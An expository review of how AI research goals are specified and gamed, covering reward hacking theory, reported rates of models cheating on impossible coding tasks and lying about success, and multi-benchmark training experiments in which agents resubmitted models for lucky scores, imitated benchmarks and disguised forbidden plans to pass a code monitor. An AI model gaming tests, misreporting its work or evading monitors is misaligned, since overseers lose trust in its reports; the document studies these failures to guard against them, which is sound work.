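Gao and colleagues found that optimising against a reward model for long enough lowers real performance. This should not happen if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of quality, because the features that earn undeserved reward may be ones that people actively dislike.

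The best-of-150 calculation also assumes independence, so it may be too optimistic about real research. Selection can fail even when errors don't favour bad work. Kwa and colleagues describe another case in which the error averages zero at every level of quality, but is large for ordinary candidates and absent for outstanding ones. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from ordinary candidates, and stricter selection eventually stops yielding better work.

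### Attributes left out of the objective

A score can also miss the goal because people left something out of it, often knowingly, since some things are hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model an agent whose objective mentions only some of the attributes that a person values. They prove that optimising any such objective will eventually push the person's overall utility below any level one cares to name, if certain conditions hold:

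- The person always wants more of every attribute, and the agent's objective always increases with the attributes it mentions.
- The attributes compete under a shared limit, so that once the agent reaches it, more of one means less of another.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute are a typical reason.
- The agent continues until its objective is as high as it can go.
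- An omitted attribute can fall far enough to do the damage.

Suppose an agent has 100 hours to divide between raising a benchmark score ($x$ hours) and checking that the improvement is real ($y$ hours). The laboratory's utility is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, so both activities matter and have diminishing returns. The agent's objective includes only $\sqrt{x}$, and it starts from a plan with 10 hours for raising the score and 90 for checking.

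| Hours on the score | Hours on checking | Agent's objective | Laboratory's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

At first the agent's objective and the laboratory's utility both rise, because the original plan spent too much time on checking. After 50 hours utility starts to fall while the objective keeps rising, and after 90 hours the laboratory is worse off than at the start. The objective never reflects this loss. The final plan includes no checking, which illustrates a simpler result in the same paper that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its minimum.

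The laboratory's utility cannot fall below 10 because nobody can spend fewer than zero hours on checking. The theorem's unlimited losses require an omitted attribute that can get much worse, such as the harm from releasing an unsafe model. The theorem also assumes that the attributes share a limit, which may not always hold in research. A cleaner experiment may make a result both stronger and easier to check, and an agent that raises the score that way does not reduce the omitted attribute.

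### Why an unhackable proxy is so rare

A developer might hope to find a proxy that is simpler than the true aim but can never mislead. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make this precise for reinforcement learning, where an agent follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

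$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected total rewards under the two functions. In other words, moving from one policy to the other looks like an improvement under the proxy and is a deterioration in truth. The proxy is unhackable if no such pair exists.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that over the set of all policies, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same value. In the second case, either the proxy is useless or there is nothing to optimise.

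The condition is so demanding because an agent can act at random. Suppose plans A, B and C have true values of 10, 6 and 0 and proxy values of 10, 4 and 0. Both measures rank the plans in the same order. But an agent could also toss a coin to choose between A and C. That gamble has an expected value of 5 under both measures, so it scores higher than B on the proxy even though B's true value is higher. To rule out every such reversal, the proxy has to match the true reward in how far apart the plans are as well as in their order. Skalse and colleagues extend the argument to policies that choose their actions separately at each step, using the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation.

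The result holds even if the developer considers only policies whose reward is within some small margin of the best.

For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues state a theorem that there is always a useful unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward. In their example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, which all matter equally to the owner. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though this ignores the kitchen. Rewarding it only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms together, which the owner would prefer. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding a condition that fails, for instance, if every policy in the set is a mixture of the same two.

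The 150 finished methods form a finite list, so a proxy of this kind could exist for them. But the proof constructs the proxy from the true reward, which a researcher with a vague goal cannot write down. Also, a proxy that is safe for the existing methods may fail for the next one an agent invents.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers the definition too strict and looks for one that separates reasonable proxies from rewards with no clear relation to the aim. Skalse and colleagues accept much of this criticism. By their definition, a reward for washing dishes is hackable partly because it gives no credit for solving climate change, although an agent learning to wash dishes would be very unlikely to find a solution. They also stress that an agent will not necessarily hack a hackable proxy.

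### How often models cheat

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, most of them told by the researchers involved. Some describe hacking, in which a system met the letter of an objective but missed its purpose. The cases were chosen for being surprising, so the collection cannot show how common such behaviour is.

Developers can estimate how often models cheat by giving them coding tasks that have no honest solution, so that any passing score comes from cheating. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which the model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. They also cite OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, which lied about having completed an impossible task in 29% of samples. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding* reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests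 models for deception, made the GPT-5.5 measurement and found a rate of only 7% for the earlier GPT-5.4.

Cheating on Anthropic's test depended heavily on the instructions. A blog post, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, reproduces the results for five Claude models with and without a prompt that tells them not to cheat. The prompt reduced Opus 4.7's rate from 45% to 12.5%, but its predecessor, Opus 4.6, improved only from 45% to 37.5%. So part of the problem was an incomplete specification that a sentence or two could fix, though even Opus 4.7 still cheated one time in eight. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, so there could be as few as 40 attempts per condition. If so, Opus 4.6 cheated in only three fewer attempts with the prompt.

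Rates in ordinary work are much lower. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that OpenAI examined real coding tasks from its own employees and found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of them. OpenAI's examples included making up research results. This figure covers different behaviours from the impossible tasks, so the two do not measure the same tendency. But the trend was in the wrong direction here too, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* describes a greater tendency than in GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

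Cheating also makes it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026, it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours if the same attempts counted as successes. Another way of scoring them gave 71 hours.

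The higher figures are also unreliable because only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR did not think the model was far ahead of its rivals. For someone who wants to know how much work the model will do without cheating, 11.3 hours is the most useful of the three figures. It may understate what the model could do, though, because the model might have been able to solve properly some of the tasks it cheated on.

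### Good enough over the range searched

A practical researcher could reply that a proxy need not be perfect, only good enough over the range the search covers, and that people often use imperfect measures successfully. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect proxies for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five but not in the other four.

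Several of the results support this reply. In the best-of-150 calculation, true quality keeps rising with the score, but more slowly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns an agent that optimises to the end, but they also prove that any increase in the objective close to the starting point is a real improvement, provided the objective contains the attributes that matter most at the current margin and the agent does not waste resources. In the example with 100 hours, this holds until the agent reaches an even split. The guarantee therefore depends on a person noticing in time to stop the agent or change the objective.

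The theorem on unhackable proxies shows only that misleading pairs of policies exist. A limited search may never find one, so the theorem doesn't refute the reply either. It does mean that a developer can't establish safety by considering only policies that score well.

Heavy-tailed errors are a more serious difficulty, because the reply works only if someone knows where the reliable range ends. With the 20-point bug, a search of only 150 candidates was already too wide, and a researcher who had checked the scoring program on 20 typical methods would probably have seen nothing wrong.

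It also assumes that people control how far the search goes. They can limit the number of candidates or the computing time, but the agent decides what kinds of solution to try. The tests on impossible tasks suggest that a model may cheat when honest methods fail. In open research, nobody knows in advance whether a problem has an honest solution, so a researcher may set an impossible task without realising it.

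## Specifying a goal with several benchmarks and hidden tests

A laboratory that doesn't trust a single score can add more measures, hoping that a shortcut that raises one won't raise the others. Chen and colleagues tried this on ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each failure, AI agents searched for a way to train a small language model out of it. The agents made some progress on all ten, including on tests they had not optimised for.

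### The parts of the specification

Chen and colleagues began by narrowing each failure to one behaviour. They define "deception" as a model stating something it knows to be false when someone pressures it. They treat lying on instruction as a separate problem, since a fix for one may not help with the other. This answers a question that the honesty assignment left open, but it also means the results don't cover models that mislead people by leaving things out.

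The rest of the specification had seven parts.

| Part | What it consists of | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Scored benchmarks | Three to five tests of the same failure, with different sources or framings | A method that suits the quirks of one test |
| Combined score | The geometric mean of the gap closed on each benchmark | A large gain on one test that hides a lack of progress on another |
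| Capability check | Tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following | A model that is safer only because training has damaged it |
| Hidden benchmark | A further test of the same failure, in files the agents cannot read | A method that works only on the scored tests |
| Code monitor | A Claude model that reads each program before it runs | Training on test data, or copying a stronger model's answers |
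| Frozen description | A short paper on the method, which the agent writes before training | An explanation that the agent makes up to fit the result |
| Petri audit | A Claude model that invents new situations and tries to provoke the failure | A model that behaves well only on fixed test questions |

People checked each benchmark before they let the agents optimise it. They read about 25 questions and 25 responses to make sure that the labels were right and that the model was showing the failure rather than misunderstanding the question. They also required the untrained model to score between 0.05 and 0.9, because a higher score would leave little to improve and a lower one might mean that the model lacked some basic skill.

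The agents had less opportunity to attack the scoring than in the weak-to-strong experiment, because they submitted a trained model instead of predictions. A separate program tested the model and returned only summary scores.

The code monitor enforces a rule that can't be built into the score. An agent could have asked Claude to write good answers and trained the small model to copy them. This would have raised the score without producing a method that works when no better model is available. A second monitor compares the frozen description with the code and rejects the method if they differ or if the description omits something needed to repeat the work.

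### Combining the scores

For each benchmark $b$, Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the possible improvement a method achieves:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is a perfect score of 1. The formula resembles PGR, with a perfect score in place of a trained ceiling model. The agents then optimise the geometric mean over all $n$ benchmarks:

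$$\text{overall score} = \left(\prod_{b=1}^{n} \text{closed}(b)\right)^{1/n}$$

Suppose a method closes 0.6, 0.5 and 0.05 of the gap on three benchmarks. The arithmetic mean is 1.15 / 3 = 0.38, which looks respectable. The geometric mean is the cube root of 0.015 (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.05), or 0.25. If the method made no progress on the third benchmark, or made the model worse on it, the overall score would be zero however well the method did on the other two.

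The formula also changes which improvements raise the overall score most. Raising the weakest fraction from 0.05 to 0.10 lifts the overall score from 0.25 to 0.31, while raising the strongest from 0.60 to 0.65 adds less than 0.01. An arithmetic mean would rise by the same amount in both cases.

This made a large difference in one sycophancy run where the agents could use only ordinary supervised fine-tuning (training the model to reproduce example answers). Their best method closed 37% of the gap on a benchmark about giving feedback but only 1.1% on one about judging personal conflicts, and its overall score was 4.5%.

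With a rule this strict, every good method scores zero if one benchmark is a poor measure that no legitimate method can do better on. Checking the benchmarks therefore matters more than it would with an ordinary average.

### What the agents achieved

A team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. Four other agents first surveyed the published methods. Each of the five then repeatedly proposed a method, wrote the description, got the code approved, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and posted the score where the others could see it. A run lasted until the scores stopped improving, up to a limit of 48 hours. Nine of the ten teams tried between 151 and 221 methods each, while the team working on reward hacking tried 44.

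The winning method for deception addressed false statements inserted into the target model's input. The model could name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but it would go along with a passage that named Sydney. Training it to ignore such text would also have taught it to ignore legitimate instructions, so the agents built pairs of examples that were identical except that the inserted statement was true in one and false in the other. They trained the model to accept the true statement and correct the false one, so it could tell the examples apart only by whether the statement was true.

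| Failure | Gap closed | What the hidden benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Text adventures in which reward conflicts with ethics |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | A model that uses tools |
| Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful help) | 67% | Unfamiliar jailbreaks |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, and new occupations |
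| Privacy violation | 57% | Cases under a regulation absent from the scored tests |
| Power seeking | 41% | New games from a scored benchmark |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Longer conversations with false assumptions |

The percentages can't be used to rank the failures by difficulty, because the target models and tests differ. They are also somewhat too high, because each is the best of many noisy scores.

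The results on the hidden benchmarks are better evidence. For all ten failures, the method with the highest overall score also beat the untrained model on these benchmarks. But some of the benchmarks are more demanding than others. The one for prompt injection gives the model a new kind of task, while the one for power seeking only changes the games.

For each failure, Chen and colleagues then chose the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark and used it to train a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The larger models also improved on the hidden benchmark. This suggests that the methods did not depend on a peculiarity of one small model, although the largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters.

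### Comparison with human researchers

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and knew which benchmarks would count. The team implemented each idea and trained the model three times with different random seeds.

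The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On jailbreaks, for example, it closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, so the comparison is mainly between one attempt and many. The geometric mean makes a single attempt especially risky, because an idea that works well on two benchmarks and not at all on a third scores zero. Every human idea scored zero on social bias, but the agents needed 6.7 hours to find a method that scored above zero. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison is not direct, but take it as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

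Starting from human ideas did not help either, as thirty runs that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. In the weak-to-strong experiment, short human directions had improved the result. One possible reason for the difference is that all of these agents started with a survey of the literature, which may already have supplied the variety that directions provided before. In single runs on sycophancy without internet access, agents with the survey closed 29.4% of the gap and agents without it closed 20.7%, but repeated runs of the same setup varied by more than this difference.

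### Optimising a single benchmark

To find out whether they needed several benchmarks, Chen and colleagues ran a prompt-injection team scored on only one, Open Prompt Injection. They then tested the team's winning method on the two benchmarks they had removed from the score and on the usual hidden benchmark.

| Benchmark | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection (optimised) | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction attacks | −11.9% |
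| Tensor Trust, hijacking attacks | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent (the usual hidden benchmark) | 69.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the two Tensor Trust results that the method had learned something specific to one benchmark. They do not discuss the large gain on InjecAgent, which appears only in their chart. That gain means that the method did generalise in one direction. It also means that the method would have passed a specification with one scored benchmark and one hidden one, even though it left the model slightly worse against extraction attacks and hardly better against hijacking.

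A larger test on jailbreaks gave a clearer result. Each of three teams of eight agents optimised a different benchmark, and the teams together trained and scored 453 methods. On the three benchmarks, the median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap. But when the researchers tried each team's best method on three benchmarks it had not optimised, the average score changed by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

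So one benchmark was not enough for either failure, while the main runs, which used three to five, did produce methods that worked on a hidden test. Nobody tested whether two would be enough or whether ten would be better. Variety may matter more than number. The three scored benchmarks for deception all come from MASK, but they put pressure on the model in different ways, and the winning method still improved results on a hidden benchmark from another source. Chen and colleagues recommend using as many benchmarks as possible because it is hard to predict which ones will lead to general improvements. However, people have to check each added benchmark, and any one of them can reduce the overall score to zero.

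### Audits as a test and as a target

Petri, an open-source auditing tool, relies on fewer assumptions about what a failure will look like. The auditor receives a description of the failure and invents a new situation that might provoke it, in a conversation of one, three or five turns. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. In these audits, the trained models were safer than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length.

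For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different points on the leaderboard.

| Method audited | Deception rating | Prompt injection rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Near the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On prompt injection, the winner closed 86% of the gap between the untrained model's audit rating and a perfect 1, close to its 79% on the benchmarks. On deception, it closed only 28% of the gap, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. The audit counts the worst moment of a conversation, so the two measures need not agree, but the difference is large enough to doubt that this method removed most of the model's deception.

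Most of the improvement in the audits also came in the lower half of the leaderboard, and the method that won on deception did no better than a mid-ranked one. The benchmarks may have produced all the general improvement they could, or these small models may have been as safe as half an hour of training can make them. Methods may also keep improving, but too slowly for a test of four methods per failure to detect. Chen and colleagues did not run the experiments that would distinguish between these explanations.

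In other runs they used Petri as the score itself. Twelve agents worked for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, and twelve more on one with 72 billion, trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. A plain geometric mean would be zero if even one of the ten failed to improve, so the researchers changed the formula to

$$\frac{|I|}{10}\left(\prod_{i \in I} c_i\right)^{1/|I|}$$

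where $c_i$ is the gap closed on behaviour $i$ and $I$ is the set of behaviours that improved. This avoids the zeros but has an odd side effect. Suppose a method closes 40% of the gap on nine behaviours and none on the tenth, for a score of 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36. If it also closed 1% on the tenth, its score would drop to 0.28, because the tiny fraction would now count in the mean. Progress on the tenth behaviour raises the score only once it exceeds about 14%. The agents do not seem to have exploited this, since most of their best accepted methods for the smaller model improved all ten behaviours.

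The experiment closest to real use was also scored with Petri. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best, with around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

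The seven-point difference makes the agent seem closer to replacing the normal training than it was. The agent was optimising for this particular audit, and because Petri supplied the score, it can't also serve as an independent test of the result. Chen and colleagues also caution that they measured only the ten failures, not alignment in general.

### Methods that stop just inside the limits

The capability check rejects a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lies entirely below the interval for the untrained model. With 200 instruction-following prompts and a score of around 70%, each interval extends about 6 points either way, so a model can lose almost 13 points and still pass. Chen and colleagues put the limit at roughly 11 to 13 points. They run the check on every method, and catching a 3-point loss with the same rule would take about 3,600 prompts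 each time.

The winning methods caused much of the capability loss that the limit allowed. Instruction-following got worse for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The reward-hacking winner also lost 10 points on arithmetic. Any one drop in instruction-following could be chance, but ten out of ten is hard to explain that way. The agents gained nothing by preserving more capability than the limit required, so they had no reason to avoid methods that reduced it within the limit. The researchers acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not establish that capability is unchanged. It also covers only three kinds of ability, and the trained models may have lost others that nobody measured.

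In the week-long runs, a separate check rejected models that refused harmless requests more often than before training. The highest-scoring method for the 32-billion-parameter model closed 48% of the gap but failed this check, and the best method to pass closed 21.6%. Without the check, a much less helpful model would have had the top score. Of 73 rejections, 69 involved excessive refusal. The best accepted method for the 72-billion-parameter model passed by 0.001 points on a ten-point scale.

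A search that keeps the highest score tends to find methods close to the limits people set, so those limits have to be where people want them. The refusal check worked because the researchers had anticipated that a model could easily look safe by refusing more. They also checked for models that produced gibberish, which a judge would rate as harmless, and for models that had learned to recognise an audit. They would have had no check for a shortcut they had not thought of.

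### Cheating under the code monitor

After each run, a monitor read the records of the agents' work, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed anything suspicious. Claude confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). Some attempts fell into more than one category of cheating.

| Kind of cheating | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score | 26 |
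| Writing training data that imitated a benchmark's format | 10 |
| Disguising a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it | 8 |

Only one of these methods was among the top three methods for its failure, and it got there through a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked well. None was reported as a winner. The researchers could discourage resubmission by averaging several scores for each method. Imitating a benchmark is harder to rule out, because the agents knew the benchmarks' names and could search the web. Deciding whether something is a general exercise or a copy of the test also takes judgement.

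The 2.4% figure includes only what the monitor caught. The agents and the final reviewer were the same model, so they may have the same blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring or report only its favourable runs.

### Failures without a benchmark

All of this depends on someone having already turned the failure into a test. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* has a retitled version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already understand well enough to measure. The new version also describes the human ideas as "one-shot" and general capability as "largely" preserved.

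The retitled version also changes the description of what decides whether a method works. It replaces "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" with "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which it contrasts with open-ended human judgement. The new wording is more accurate, because fallible people chose the benchmarks and language models grade some of the answers. It is still fair to say that this work is easier to check than the hard-to-supervise tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

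Some failures have no benchmark for the agents to optimise, because they are new or were too minor in earlier models for anyone to build one. Others may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which makes each measurement too slow for an agent to try hundreds of methods. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which failures the next generation of AI systems will show, using the record of earlier generations. They also propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. The tool could save people much of the work of building benchmarks, but someone would still have to notice the behaviour and recognise it as a failure.

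## Learning what counts as good research from people

When no benchmark exists, a laboratory can ask people which research they think is good and turn their answers into a score. People can write down their criteria or choose between papers, and an agent can also treat their instructions as evidence of what they want. These methods all depend on people recognising good research, which they seem to do poorly when nobody has tried the idea yet.

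### Rubrics taken from published papers

A rubric breaks a judgement of quality into smaller ones. A judge, usually a language model, decides whether the work meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the work meets it and 0 otherwise.

Experts need a lot of time to write a separate rubric for every research goal. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had language models extract rubrics from published papers instead. They wanted to train a model to write research plans, and they processed each paper as follows:

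1. One model reads the paper and describes up to three insights that were new to it.
2. For each insight, it writes a research goal that describes the problem as the researchers faced it beforehand. It also writes 15 criteria that a valid plan must meet, and a reference solution.
3. Another model cuts each list to 10 criteria, grades the candidates and keeps the best one.

Goel and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write plans, which a frozen copy of the same model graded. Grading was easier than writing because the grader had the rubric and the reference solution, while the writer had only the goal. A criterion counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan followed all seven general guidelines, such as giving a specific solution and overlooking no flaws, and all criteria had equal weight. Because rubrics tend to reward length and plans grew much longer in early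 runs, the researchers deducted a full point from any plan over 750 words.

One of their goals is to design a system that improves the documentation of software tools by observing how language models use the tools. About half of its criteria repeat requirements in the goal, such as full automation. One of the others requires a rule that stops the revisions by comparing consecutive versions of the documentation. The paper's own system probably worked this way, and a plan with a different but equally good stopping rule could lose the point. A rubric extracted from a paper tends to favour that paper's solution, and no such paper exists for an unsolved problem.

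A poor plan can also score well on a sensible rubric. Suppose a laboratory wants to find out whether chat models lie about their programming mistakes, and it receives two plans.

- Plan A gives models from three developers 1,000 tasks each, half of them impossible, and asks whether they succeeded. It counts a lie when a model's written reasoning admits failure but its answer claims success.
- Plan B tests one model and counts a lie when the model sees its program fail and still claims success. The researchers first train a copy of the model to lie about its failures, and check that their measure catches the copy.

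| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishes lies from honest mistakes | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Compares conditions with and without a reason to lie | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a sample size and a statistical test | 2 | Yes | No |
| Tests models from several developers | 1 | Yes | No |
| Uses equally hard tasks in both conditions | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | **1.0** | **0.7** |

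Plan A is worse because a model that never admits failure in its written reasoning would get a perfect record however often it lied. Plan B's deliberately dishonest copy could reveal this kind of blind spot. The laboratory could add a criterion that requires such a check, but only if someone had already thought of the problem. Similarly, the guideline against overlooked flaws helps only if the grader notices the flaw.

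### What experts thought of the plans

Goel and colleagues asked 25 machine learning experts to compare plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals. Three experts judged the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and rated its plans 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3 for the untrained model's.

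| Question | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Which better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is the sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

Training made the plans more thorough but also more complicated. The grader was bad at detecting the added complexity. As training went on, it gave the plans increasingly high scores for efficiency, while Claude Sonnet 4, an outside grader, gave them lower ones. After about 120 training steps the two graders' overall scores diverged too, a case of overoptimising a learned score, and Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100. They suspect superfluous detail was misleading the grader.

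The experts considered 84% of the extracted criteria at least necessary for a good plan. This is good evidence that models can extract sensible criteria from papers, but it doesn't show that the criteria are sufficient, and Plan A would have failed despite meeting five reasonable criteria.

The experts also seem to have agreed very little about individual plans. All three preferred the same plan for only 33 goals, choosing the trained model's plan for 31 and the other plan for 2. If each expert had independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan, all three would have preferred it for about 34 goals ($0.7^3 = 0.343$) and the other plan for about 3 ($0.3^3 = 0.027$). The actual figures are close to these, so the experts showed little sign of agreeing on which plans were better, beyond a general preference for the trained model.

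Model judges did not match the experts closely either. The majority vote of three leading models agreed with the experts' consensus at a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Goel and colleagues conclude that automated grades are noisy for single plans but useful on average. But the average can also be biased. Earlier studies cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that, compared with expert reviewers, models reviewing papers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty.

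People still choose the goal in this method. Goel and colleagues deliberately leave judgements of novelty and scientific value to the researcher who writes the goal, so their rubrics help an agent plan an investigation but not decide what is worth investigating.

### Predicting which papers researchers will cite

Citations are one possible source of information about which ideas are worth pursuing. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact. They define the impact of a paper $p$ as

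$$I(p) = \lim_{N\to\infty}\sum_{t=1}^{N} E[c_t(p)],$$

where $c_t(p)$ is the number of new citations in year $t$. Nobody can observe this sum, so in practice they use the citations a paper has received so far. From 2.1 million papers they made 720,341 pairs, each from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations. A judge model reads the two titles and abstracts, reasons about them and picks a paper. During training it receives

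$$r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if it picks the more cited paper}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The trained judge then supplies the score for another model, which proposes follow-up ideas to a published paper. The second model writes a group of $G$ ideas, the judge compares every pair, and idea $o_i$ earns its share of wins:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} s(o_i,o_j),$$

where $s(o_i,o_j)$ is 1 if $o_i$ wins and 0 if it loses. In a group of five, an idea that wins three of its four comparisons scores 0.75. The score is only relative, so the best idea in a poor group still earns 1.

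The judge learned to predict citations well, and what it learned carried over to newer papers and to other measures of reception. These are the results for the version with 30 billion parameters:

| Which paper has... | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| more citations (main test) | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| more citations (papers from 2025, after the training period) | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| higher review scores at a machine learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
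| more online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

An answer counted as correct only if the judge picked the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model, scored 81.6% on the main test. Another version of the judge, trained only on computer science papers, improved from 64.4% to 70.9% on physics. The judge also kept most of its advantage on pairs linked to the same university researcher and on pairs about similar topics, so it was not simply recognising famous laboratories or fashionable subjects.

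The test across time is weaker evidence of taste than it appears. The definition covers all future citations, but papers from 2025 had little time to collect any, so the test shows that the judge can predict how researchers first receive a paper. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first. The judge also reads only titles and abstracts, so it can't check whether a result is true. A model that optimises for the judge's ratings may learn mainly to write abstracts that look promising.

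Tong and colleagues refer to David Hume's view that a standard of taste can come from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Citations only loosely reflect such a verdict, because researchers also cite work out of habit or to criticise it. A whole field can also share a mistake, as physicists did when they believed in the luminiferous aether. If alignment researchers relied on a flawed honesty test, papers that used the test would keep citing it, and a judge trained on those citations would learn to favour similar papers.

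The evidence for better ideas is also thinner than the evidence for better predictions. Three language models judged the ideas by majority vote, and nobody carried any of them out. The trained model's ideas beat those of its untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons. But the figure was already 73.0% when an untrained judge supplied the reward, so most of the improvement over 50% did not require citation data.

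Researchers have also begun to model the taste of individuals, as in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026). A developer who used such a model as a criterion would need a reason to trust that person's taste over other people's.

### Treating a stated objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat a stated objective as evidence of what its designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. An agent that maximises a rubric score or predicted citations instead treats that measure as the goal itself.

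In their example, an engineer, Alice, rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and for preferring dirt paths to grass. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice had not considered. Her reward includes no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes it literally may drive into it. But Alice tested the robot where there was no lava, so she would have written the same reward whether or not she minded the robot driving through lava. Her reward is therefore no evidence that lava is safe.

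Suppose the true objective gives weights $w$ to various features of the robot's behaviour. The designer writes an objective $\tilde{w}$ for a training environment $\tilde{M}$, where it produces behaviour with average features $\tilde{\phi}$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write objectives that work well in the training environment. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the true objective:

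$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\,P(w)$$

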